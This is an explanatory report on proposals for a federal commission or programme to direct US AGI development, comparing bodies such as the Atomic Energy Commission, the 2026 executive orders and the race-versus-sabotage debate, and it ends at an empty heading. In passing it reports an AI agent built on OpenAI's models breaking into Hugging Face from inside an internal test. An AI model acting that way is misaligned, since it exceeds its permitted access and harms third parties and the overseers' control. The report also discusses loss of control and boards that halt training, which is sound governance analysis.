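# Proposals for a federal commission to direct AGI development, and the record of comparable bodies

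## What it would mean for a federal body to direct AGI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, lead the effort to build it in the United States. They raise the money, choose which systems to train and set the pace. Under several proposals made since 2023, the federal government would take over some or all of these decisions. The proposals range from a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended to Congress in 2024, to a cabinet department that could halt the training of new systems.

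Government control over AI comes in degrees, as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, and the greatest degree is a single AGI project that the federal government runs itself. She takes no position on whether such a project would be wise, but sets out precautions in case it happens. She also points out that the present arrangement is unusual, since the state has so far played a much smaller part in AI than it did in nuclear weapons, spaceflight and telecommunications.

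### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. Hastings-Woodhouse means AI that equals or surpasses people in every cognitive area, so a system with one serious gap would not count. Looser definitions allow a few gaps. Superintelligence, the next step up, is AI that exceeds human ability across most fields. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humanity in all strategically relevant activities. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building them, so what the term covers changes with every major release.

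The word "superintelligence" now also has an official use that has little to do with the technical one. On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "Super Intelligence" wherever it had written "artificial intelligence". The order, printed by the Hindustan Times in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, ties the new term to the definition of AI already in federal law. According to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, that definition covers any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, so a spam filter would qualify. The White House has applied the term to America.gov, a portal where people ask about government services in plain language, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Trump also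 gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, but the legal scope will not change until Congress enacts one.

A federal body can direct only what the legal definition of AGI development covers, so whoever writes that definition decides which companies and training runs the body controls. A threshold set at the wrong level, or in the wrong unit, either leaves the body with nothing to direct or brings ordinary software under its control.

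Federal orders have used different measures to decide which AI models they cover. President Biden's 2023 AI order required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses capability instead of computation. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their skill at cyber operations, so a model that was very good at biology but poor at hacking could fall outside the definition.

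The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, determines which systems it covers partly by money. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains, it covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and, where the operator offers the system to others, only if the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that the company has not offered to third parties. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That break-in began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill as introduced would apparently not have covered the event that prompted it.

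Officials can at least measure computation, hacking skill and revenue, but there is no agreed test for AGI. A statute that covered only AGI would give a federal body no authority over the training run that first produced it, because nobody could establish that the system qualified until the run was well under way or over. A workable mandate therefore has to cover systems that fall short of AGI.

### Four powers

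Federal bodies that deal with a technology hold one or more of four powers. In order of strength, they are:

- to advise, which means to study a subject and recommend action that others may ignore;
- to coordinate, which means to align the work of existing agencies through powers those agencies already have;
- to permit or forbid what companies and other outsiders do;
- to fund and run the work, which means to choose the goal, pay for it, and employ or contract the people who pursue it.

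In Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to form a clearing house that finds flaws in software and ranks them for repair. Each agency keeps the authority and budget it already had, and AI companies take part voluntarily. An order of this kind can coordinate agencies and set deadlines, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has withheld.

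To direct AGI development in the full sense, a body would have to decide what gets built, by whom, with what money, and when work stops. It would need both the power to forbid projects and the power to fund and run them. A regulator that can only forbid can reject applications, but it cannot get a slower, safer design built if no company wants to build it. A funding agency can run its own project carefully, but it cannot stop companies with their own capital from training whatever they choose. If one of those companies reached AGI first, the agency would have directed very little of its development.

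A government that can buy enough of a resource can, in practice, stop others from using it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how this might work under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president control the distribution of essential materials and services and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. If the government used the act to claim most of the country's advanced computing for its own project, other developers would have too little to train on. This would amount to a ban on rival training runs, without nationalising any company. She adds that lawyers dispute whether the act allows this, especially without the consent of Congress or the courts.

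She also sees a danger in letting the same people run the project and decide whether to stop it, since a project's leaders have strong reasons to keep it going. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts inside the project binding authority to approve or reject the training of new models.

Some advocates of strong control want the United States to be able to forbid dangerous AI development, but not to direct it or build AI itself. Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere under international agreement. That requires monitoring and enforcement, but no federal laboratory. They grant that a national project would make safeguards easier to impose and would limit the spread of dangerous systems, but they rate its risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high because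 it would be a race.

Four existing or recent bodies show where the boundaries fall:

- The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors and can order one to shut down, but it cannot make a utility build one, so it permits and forbids without directing.
- NASA chooses, pays for and runs its own missions, yet private rockets get their launch licences from the Federal Aviation Administration, so NASA directs a programme and not an industry.
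- DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, picks projects and pays universities and companies to carry them out, but a team with other money can carry on without its consent.
- The National Space Council, a White House panel of senior officials, aligned the space policies of different departments and could neither license a launch nor buy a rocket, so it coordinated.

The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress voted to abolish in 1974, came closest to holding both powers over a whole technology.

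### Legal forms

The powers a body can hold depend partly on where it sits in the government. The proposals and precedents use four main forms.

| Form | Who creates it | Who pays for it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission in the legislative branch | Congress, by statute; congressional leaders usually choose the members | Congress, through appropriations | Congress, by repeal or by letting its mandate or money lapse |
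| Multi-member agency | Congress, by statute; the president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them | Congress, and in some cases the companies it regulates, through fees | Congress, by statute |
| Cabinet department | Congress, by statute; the president nominates the secretary and the Senate confirms | Congress, through appropriations | Congress, by statute |
| Task force under a presidential order | The president | Existing agencies, from money that Congress has already given them | The president or a successor, by a new order |

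A commission in the legislative branch can do little more than advise. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that people appointed by congressional leaders may not make binding rules or enforce the law, because only officers of the United States, appointed as the Constitution requires, may do so. Congressional leaders appoint the members of the US-China commission, which is in the legislative branch. It could recommend a national AGI programme to Congress, but no statute could have let members chosen this way issue a licence or stop a training run.

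A multi-member agency can do both. Its members vote, usually serve fixed and staggered terms, and often have removal protection, a law that lets the president dismiss a commissioner only for stated causes. These features suit permit decisions, because companies want rules that stay the same from year to year. They suit an urgent engineering project less well, because it needs someone who can settle disputes the same day. In a cabinet department, the secretary can do that, and the president can dismiss the secretary at will. The Department of Energy already oversees a network of national laboratories in this way. However, a department's priorities can change with each president or secretary.

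The attraction of a task force is that a president can set one up in a day. In October 2026, Trump put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). But a president can end a task force just as quickly. Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to share the results of safety tests on large models, was revoked by Trump in January 2025. Hastings-Woodhouse calls it the only binding federal regulation aimed specifically at frontier AI. Executive orders also provide no money. Trump's June 2026 order was "subject to the availability of appropriations", the standard phrase for work that must be funded from money Congress has already granted.

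### Who decides at the end of 2026

No federal body directs AGI development today. Companies decide what to train and when, and the government acts as their customer, tester and adviser. Barnett and Scher call this arrangement "Light-Touch" and doubt that it can last. They expect governments to step in as AI gains military and economic importance, a prediction that events in 2026 partly support.

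The government can buy AI products or refuse to buy them. It runs America.gov on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over safety limits in models the military wanted to use. According to CNN's *White House to meet with top AI companies*, the label bars the military and organisations that work with it from using Anthropic's products, and no American company had received it before. Anthropic has contested it in court. Losing the government as a customer can hurt a company badly, but the company can still train what it likes.

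The government's role as tester rests on Trump's Executive Order 14409. Developers may give officials access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. The administration finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither side has to publish the results, or even disclose that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that his company had submitted its Astra model. Outsiders cannot tell from this information how strict the tests are, or whether a poor result has ever changed a company's plans.

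The advice takes the form of an accord that Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed in September. Members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January 2027. A day later, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary and noted that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

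The government's treatment of Anthropic in June is hard to reconcile with this picture. Ten days after Trump signed the order that disclaimed any licensing, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of the company's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, fearing that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic disputed the flaw's severity but complied, and both models went offline worldwide. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the standoff lasted nearly three weeks. When it ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.

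For those weeks the executive branch exercised an improvised veto over model releases, and it needed no new agency to do so. But it used that veto on models Anthropic had already built and launched, and export law gave it no authority over what the company trained next. Neither side explained which technical changes had secured the approval, so other developers learned little about what would pass.

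Congress could replace it with something firmer. Democrats won both chambers in November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, but Trump remains president. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), an overview by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes support in both parties for rules on frontier models, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, was still in committee. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying even against a House select panel on AI, which would have no power over companies, to protect their own jurisdictions.

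## The proposals for a national AGI programme

Two of the main proposals for federal direction of AGI involve programmes. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a single programme in November 2024, and the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from January 2025, calls for several at once. Charles Jennings, an entrepreneur and former technology executive, proposed a commission in 2023. In a fourth proposal, Hastings-Woodhouse designs a board to restrain a federal project that somebody else has decided to start.

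### A programme built on contracts

The US-China commission put the AGI programme first among the 32 recommendations in its 2024 annual report (MeriTalk). It asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (The Washington Times, 2024). The commission defines AGI as a system that is at least as good as people across all cognitive domains and also outperforms the sharpest human minds at every task. A model that could do the work of an average accountant, engineer or lawyer might meet the first standard but would fail the second, so officials could disagree about whether the programme had reached its goal.

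The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear contracting authority, so that agencies could sign contracts lasting more than one budget year with AI, cloud computing and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI work a DX rating, the highest priority rating in the defence supply system, so that suppliers would fill those orders before all others. Congress would still have to provide the money, since the rating only gives orders priority. MeriTalk incorrectly described it as a source of top funding.

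These tools would help an official who already knew what to buy, but the commission named no agency, board or director to run the programme. It also proposed no budget, no safety testing requirement and no deadline for the programme to succeed or close. Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project makes these gaps more conspicuous, because a general ran that project and its goal was to build a weapon.

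Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios in February 2025 that the programme would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pointed out that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme had also relied on contracts with industry. In both cases, however, a government organisation decided what the contractors should build. NASA could write a specification for a moon rocket and reject hardware that failed to meet it. Nobody can yet write an equivalent specification for AGI, and the companies that would receive the contracts know more about the work than the officials who would award them. Under a loosely written contract, the companies would still choose what to train, while receiving public money and priority access to chips.

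Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He replied that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that the country would have to confront risks along the way. His answer addressed who should own AGI, but not the worry that its owner might be unable to control it. Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, had raised this objection the day after the commission published its report. *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024) called a race to AGI a "suicide race".

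The commissioners justified the race by pointing to China. Jacob Helberg, who was then also an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Martina and Tong that China was racing towards AGI. Kuiken had told his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was ahead, so his argument did not depend on Helberg's claim being true. This is a sensible reason for precaution, but it does not show how large the programme should be, because it supports spending one billion dollars as much as spending a trillion. The commission did not propose a budget, which would have required it to say how large a risk it was guarding against.

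### Several programmes and a general

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, shared the commission's worry about China but gave more thought to organisation. It argued that the United States had better-performing models, but that China was better organised to pursue AGI. Two institutes in Beijing had openly adopted AGI as their goal, while the United States had no named national AGI programme. The think tank criticised the Biden administration for favouring small pilot programmes over "moonshots", or large, ambitious projects.

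The memo also defines AGI differently, as a series of levels, following a scale that researchers at Google DeepMind devised. The think tank expected the next level to arrive during 2025. This definition sets no single point at which AGI is achieved, which suits the think tank's plan for parallel programmes to acquire AGI systems and applications for national security. Different programmes could try different technical approaches, so that one failure would not end the whole effort.

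The plan has four organisational parts:

- a large computing cluster on a military base in the Washington region, which a general would lead and the president's "AI czar", the White House official responsible for AI policy, would oversee;
- a steering committee that would report directly to the president for six months and turn pilot programmes into several projects on the Manhattan model;
- a small team of technology strategists in the vice president's office, who would work full-time on long-term competition in fields such as energy, networks and advanced computing;
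- a national infrastructure bank that would offer loans, loan guarantees and equity investment for large AGI facilities.

The think tank chose a military base because it expected quicker permits and construction there, and because the government would have the resulting AI applications close at hand. It modelled the cluster's chain of command on Operation Warp Speed, the 2020 programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines, and the steering committee on the National Defense Research Committee of 1940, whose scientists worked on radar and the atomic bomb.

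How the parts would fit together is less clear. The general would answer to the AI czar, the committee to the president and the strategists to the vice president, while the National Security Council would separately prepare options for disrupting hostile AGI systems. If the committee wanted to move chips from the general's cluster to a rival programme and the general objected, only the president could settle the dispute. The committee would disband after six months, probably long before any of the programmes finished, and the plan names no successor.

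The think tank maintained that the country could afford several programmes because AGI, unlike the space race, is "not a pure hardware game". Yet much of its memo emphasises hardware. The think tank counted China's electricity supply, about twice America's in 2022, as an advantage in running AI, and asked for a world-class cluster and a bank to pay for more infrastructure. If computing power is that important, each additional programme leaves less for the others. The think tank did not state what the programmes would cost, although it asked for funds that would "completely support" them along with all civilian government AI. The infrastructure bank would reduce the demand on federal budgets by drawing in private capital, but an investor with a minority stake in a data centre does not usually choose what its tenants train there.

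The Special Competitive Studies Project would restrict private developers more than the US-China commission would. It wants compulsory cybersecurity standards for developing and deploying AGI, and strict export controls on source code, hardware designs and training data. These measures guard against thieves and hostile states, but they would not let an official stop an American company from training a model that its developers could not control. The think tank lists "the nationalization issue" as a matter for the government to clarify, so it leaves open whether the AI companies would be the programmes' contractors, partners or competitors.

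### A commission on the atomic model

Jennings came closer than either group to proposing a permanent body with authority over the technology. He argued in a 2023 Politico essay that the United States should nationalise key parts of AI and place them under a "Humane AI Commission". Ufberg writes in *What AI nationalization could really look like* (Fast Company, June 2026) that Jennings modelled the commission loosely on the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled much of American nuclear power in its early years. Jennings believes that AI is too powerful to leave to the commercial incentives of a few companies, and that people underestimate it because they compare it with familiar technologies.

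Alexander Hartley took up the comparison in an essay for the Boston Review. In a passage that Tanglao (2024) reproduces in *p0925 to whom does the world belong*, Hartley stresses that the atomic commission concentrated both ownership and authority in a part of government somewhat insulated from daily politics. He asks whether private companies should hold patents on AI at all. Ownership would give a commission more control than licensing would, because an owner can decide what to build as well as what to forbid.

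When Congress created the atomic commission in 1946, the government already owned the bomb factories and laboratories, because it had paid for them during the war. The leading AI systems, by contrast, belong to private companies and their investors. Samuel Hammond, chief economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, told Ufberg that an outright purchase was implausible, partly because the companies now cost so much and partly because the government would probably damage what it was trying to control. *History shows that nationalizing AI will likely suffocate US innovation*, an opinion piece in The Hill, argues that nationalising AI infrastructure would repeat policies that held back innovation in the past.

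Jennings has since narrowed his proposal. After Anthropic's Mythos model raised new fears about AI and national security in 2026, he again called for the government to test and approve the most advanced systems, but he no longer wants it to operate them. His plan is now closer to the Food and Drug Administration, which reviews medicines before companies may sell them. AI companies would keep their systems and profits, but would have to convince a group of experts that a powerful model was safe before releasing it. This is stricter than Trump's Executive Order 14409, which lets companies choose whether to submit a model, but much weaker than the 2023 proposal, because the experts' only power would be to reject finished models.

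The comparison with medicines has a weakness, because a drug in a locked laboratory harms nobody outside it, whereas Hastings-Woodhouse argues that an AI model could cause a catastrophe during training or while its developer uses it internally. For example, a review that began shortly before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in.

Ufberg also warns that a federal agency with this power could become slow or partisan, that the companies it supervised could capture it, and that an administration hostile to civil liberties could misuse it. Licensing could also protect the largest developers, because start-ups could less easily afford approval.

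### A board that could stop the project

Hastings-Woodhouse addresses some of these dangers in a narrower setting, assuming that the government has already brought AGI development into a single project. She proposes a board with the power to hold the project back. She based the design on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance and on the rules of existing oversight bodies. These are plausible models, but the design itself has not been tried.

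She uses two bodies as models for appointments: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Department of Energy's weapons sites. The president nominates the members of both, and the Senate confirms them. The Safety Board has up to five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Its founding law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

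Such a requirement would be harder to write for AI, where researchers disagree about what counts as expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of catastrophic risk. She would therefore choose members for their knowledge of how people could lose control of AI or misuse it on a large scale. Candidates might come from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation or from independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research. The survey also found that familiarity with the basic risk concepts strongly predicted how respondents judged the risk, so her selection rule would probably produce a board more worried than the field as a whole. The board may well need that caution, but a senator who thought the fears exaggerated could object that the rule settles in advance how serious the risk is.

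The board would rule on two kinds of decision: whether to train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether to use a trained model for particular kinds of research inside the project. A single model could come before it at several points:

- before pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from data;
- after pre-training, before the further training that adapts the model and adds safety features;
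- before anyone in the project starts to use the model;
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. The team could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Changes that are easy to reverse, such as a new method of testing, might need only a simple majority. On a board of five, a two-thirds rule would require four votes, so if no party could hold more than three seats, one party could not approve a training run alone.

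Congress would make these decisions binding by writing the board's authority into law. By contrast, the Department of Energy must give the weapons-site board access and respond to its recommendations, but may reject them. Scientists had still less influence in 1945, when four physicists advised the Interim Committee, a civilian group that counselled the president on nuclear energy, but were not full members and had no power to make anyone follow their advice. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical experts to have full votes. She also wants civilians to lead the board, because AGI would have uses far beyond the military. This is hard to reconcile with the think tank's plan to put a general in charge on a military base.

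The board would share the power to stop training. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run if they suspected an imminent danger, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. The president could also order an immediate halt. If nobody below the board could resolve a safety concern, the board would decide whether to resume.

The commission would decide questions of technical safety and leave strategic questions, such as whether to negotiate with China during a pause, to others. Hastings-Woodhouse admits that the two will overlap, since members who fear that a rival is catching up may accept more danger. One advantage she sees over the present arrangement is that a single project could set the points at which it must stop without worrying that a less careful American company would overtake it, though it would still have foreign competitors.

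She expects the safety standard to stop the project at some point. Researchers cannot yet write full safety cases for models much more advanced than today's, and they may not learn how before such models are ready to train. If the board kept to the standard, pauses would be likely. The US-China commission wants a programme dedicated to racing, so if Congress added this board to it, Congress would have to specify in the law whether speed or the safety standard prevails when they conflict.

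### What each body could do

The table compares the proposals by the four powers. Jennings has two rows because the powers he wants have changed.

| Proposal | Advise | Coordinate | Permit or forbid | Fund and run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China commission: one programme | No | Left to the executive branch | No | Funds work through contracts; names nobody to run it |
| Special Competitive Studies Project: several programmes | Strategy team under the vice president | Steering committee, for six months | Security standards and export controls, but no power to stop training | Yes, including a cluster under a general |
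| Jennings, 2023: a commission | Not its main purpose | Not its main purpose | Yes, on the atomic model | Yes, for key parts of AI |
| Jennings, 2026: expert review | No | No | Yes, before release | No |
| Hastings-Woodhouse: a board within a project | No | No | Yes, but only within the project | No; the project's leaders do this |

Only Jennings's original commission would have had the power both to forbid and to build, and he no longer proposes giving it the power to build. The two programmes would spend public money but could not stop a private company. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could stop the government's project, but a company outside the project could carry on unless the government had already bought up the computing power or Congress had passed a separate law.

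### What became of the proposals

Congress has not created the programme that the US-China commission requested. When Kuiken spoke to Axios in February 2025, commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was busy with its budget bill, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later. In October 2026, *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) still described Congress and the president as "far from consensus" on the government's role, and called for a bipartisan commission with public and private members to define it. That commission would be advisory, so Congress would still have to decide whether to create a body with power over AI development.

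The executive branch has gained influence over the companies by other means. Ufberg's 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, concludes that the United States has not pursued total nationalisation but is moving towards a soft form of it. The tools it lists are review before release, conditions on government purchases, and national security contracts. These are cheaper than buying a company, and officials can use many of them without a new law, which may explain why they have advanced while the larger plans have not. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a more direct route, a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable into a public fund that would hold voting shares and seats on their boards. Ufberg thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form.

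The Congress elected in November 2026 is more likely to restrain AI companies than to fund a race. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, he suggests both parties could agree to protect models from theft and tighten export controls on China. He is less sure about whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and "kill switches".

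Stronger rules would have to survive a veto from Trump, who opposes binding regulation of AI. An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even with every Democrat in favour, it would need 11 Republican senators and dozens of Republican representatives. A veto is a larger obstacle for a board that could halt training than for a programme of contracts, which would place no new limits on the companies. Trump could sign a bill for such a programme without changing his position on regulation.

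## Whether the case for central direction holds

The case for federal direction of AGI development rests on four premises:

- The first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage over the others.
- China is racing to be that country.
- Private companies cannot secure the work, or set a safe pace for it, on their own.
- An effort that the government directed would do better.

Someone could accept most of this list and still reject the conclusion. For example, a person who believes that China is racing and that American companies have poor security might want strict security rules but no federal project. The US-China commission's 2024 recommendation relied mainly on the rivalry with China, whereas events in 2026 have drawn attention to whether companies can control what they build.

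### A lasting advantage

In the technology chapter of its report, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the commission expected the country that leads in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, to shift the balance of power and reap economic benefits "far into the 21st century". This claim is about emerging technologies in general. A technological lead does not always last. The United States built the first atomic bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own four years later with the help of stolen designs.

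Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, give a reason why AGI might be different. Once AI systems can do AI research without people, a country could run huge numbers of them at once, and each generation could design a better one. They call this an "intelligence recursion". Sam Altman of OpenAI has speculated about doing a decade's worth of research in a year. At that speed, a country that started six months before its rival would make about five years' worth of ordinary progress before the rival began. It might use that lead to develop missile defences, drones and cyberweapons that could overcome the rival's nuclear forces.

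Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that such a gap would open. They note that progress between 2022 and 2025 was steady enough for China to stay only about six months behind. China could also steal a finished model, which is a set of files. A country that protected its nuclear weapons well could still retaliate, however good its rival's AI became. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* summarizes the case that superintelligence could bring dominance, but accepts that dominance would probably require undermining nuclear deterrence, which it calls "a high bar".

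Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a narrow gap today is a poor guide to the gap after machines take over the research. That is reasonable, but it means a lasting advantage depends on how much automation speeds up research. The speed-up could be smaller than they expect if, for example, automated researchers had to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments.

The advantage might also go to a country that finishes second. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) compares AI competition to a marathon as well as a sprint. A country's performance in the marathon depends on its gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that a country could lose the sprint and still pull ahead because it coped better with AI failures. He makes this claim for "plausible intermediate scenarios". It would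 not apply if the winner of the sprint could disarm every other country.

### The risk of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept that superintelligence could bring dominance, but see this as a reason not to race for it openly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), they argued that a country would try to disable a rival's project before it produced such an advantage, perhaps by quietly corrupting a training run and, if that failed, by attacking data centres. They called this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They wrote that the commission's plan "assumes that rivals will acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide", a passage quoted in Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025). Two months before the paper appeared, the think tank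 that Schmidt founded had asked for several programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is feasible because advanced AI needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide underground easily. The supply chain for chips is fragile, and security at most AI companies is lax. Hendrycks also told Lawfare that the United States could not count on a substantial lead, which a plan to race ahead of everyone else would need.

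Several critics think the threat of attack would not deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, and no single step clearly justifies an attack. A strike on an American data centre could also start a much larger war. The Pentagon's 2018 nuclear review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A RAND researcher writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat "just isn't credible". Other RAND experts cited by Semafor noted that developers can spread their work across cloud computing centres, which would leave an attacker with no single place to hit.

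A country might also misjudge what its rival is doing. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), gives the example of American spies who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, when it is preparing a national cloud service. A government could just as easily underestimate a rival. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because the Chinese company had needed far less computing power than they expected. A government that watched only chips and data centres could miss advances from better algorithms.

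Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would be a recognisable red line. They say most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. They add that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, whether or not governments had a doctrine of sabotage.

The case for central direction depends less on whether sabotage would reliably work than on whether a rival might try it. If Congress funded a programme "dedicated to racing", China would have clear evidence of American intentions and a short list of sites to watch. But a government that feared the technology itself would have much the same reason to attack a private company's data centre. The sabotage argument therefore counts against an open race by anyone, but most heavily against one the government has announced.

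Two other analyses reach similar conclusions about racing. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory and found, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, that a race to superintelligence would raise the risks of war between great powers, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the belief that the first country to reach AGI will keep an overwhelming lead is dangerous because it drives countries to race. They favour instead making American AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and developing defences against weapons that use AI. The government would have to fund much of this work, but not build AGI.

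### China's intentions

The commission's 2024 report ran to almost 800 pages but mentioned AGI only in connection with the recommendation to race for it. It described the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader varying by technology, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. This judgement compared the two countries' capabilities in many fields and did not show that Beijing had made AGI a goal.

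On the day the commission's report came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely found nothing in it to support Commissioner Jacob Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI. China's main public AI strategy, from 2017, aimed for world leadership by 2030 and an AI industry worth one trillion yuan, which Lovely converted to about $190 billion. A commercial forecast already put the Chinese market at $155 billion by then, so Lovely saw the target as ordinary industrial ambition. He compared Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, though it turned out to have four and the United States had dozens.

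Lovely's criticism of the report is convincing, but his evidence about China is weaker. A 2017 plan is little evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted in late 2024, after ChatGPT had changed expectations, and a public plan would not mention a secret programme. Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing.

Other sources offer more evidence of a Chinese national programme than the commission did. The Special Competitive Studies Project named two Beijing institutes, although a research institute's goal is not a national programme. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points to Chinese infrastructure plans worth around a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjustment for local prices, but says only that these "could be viewed as" a first move towards a national superintelligence strategy. Data centres can serve shoppers and factories as well as AGI research,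 so China could have such plans without having that strategy.

The commission's later research paper, *Two Loops* (2026), describes a different kind of competition. Open AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, reduce the computing power that Chinese manufacturers need to use AI. As factories adopt the models, they generate industrial data that can improve later systems. China could build an advantage this way even if American export controls denied it the best chips. An American AGI programme would do little to counter that advantage, because the contest would be over who puts AI to use in the physical economy.

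The public evidence shows that China is a strong competitor in AI, but not that it is racing to build AGI. Commissioner Michael Kuiken's case for precaution still holds, but precaution in the form of a declared race carries its own risk. Chinese leaders who have not yet decided whether to race may base their decision on what the US government does.

### Security at the companies

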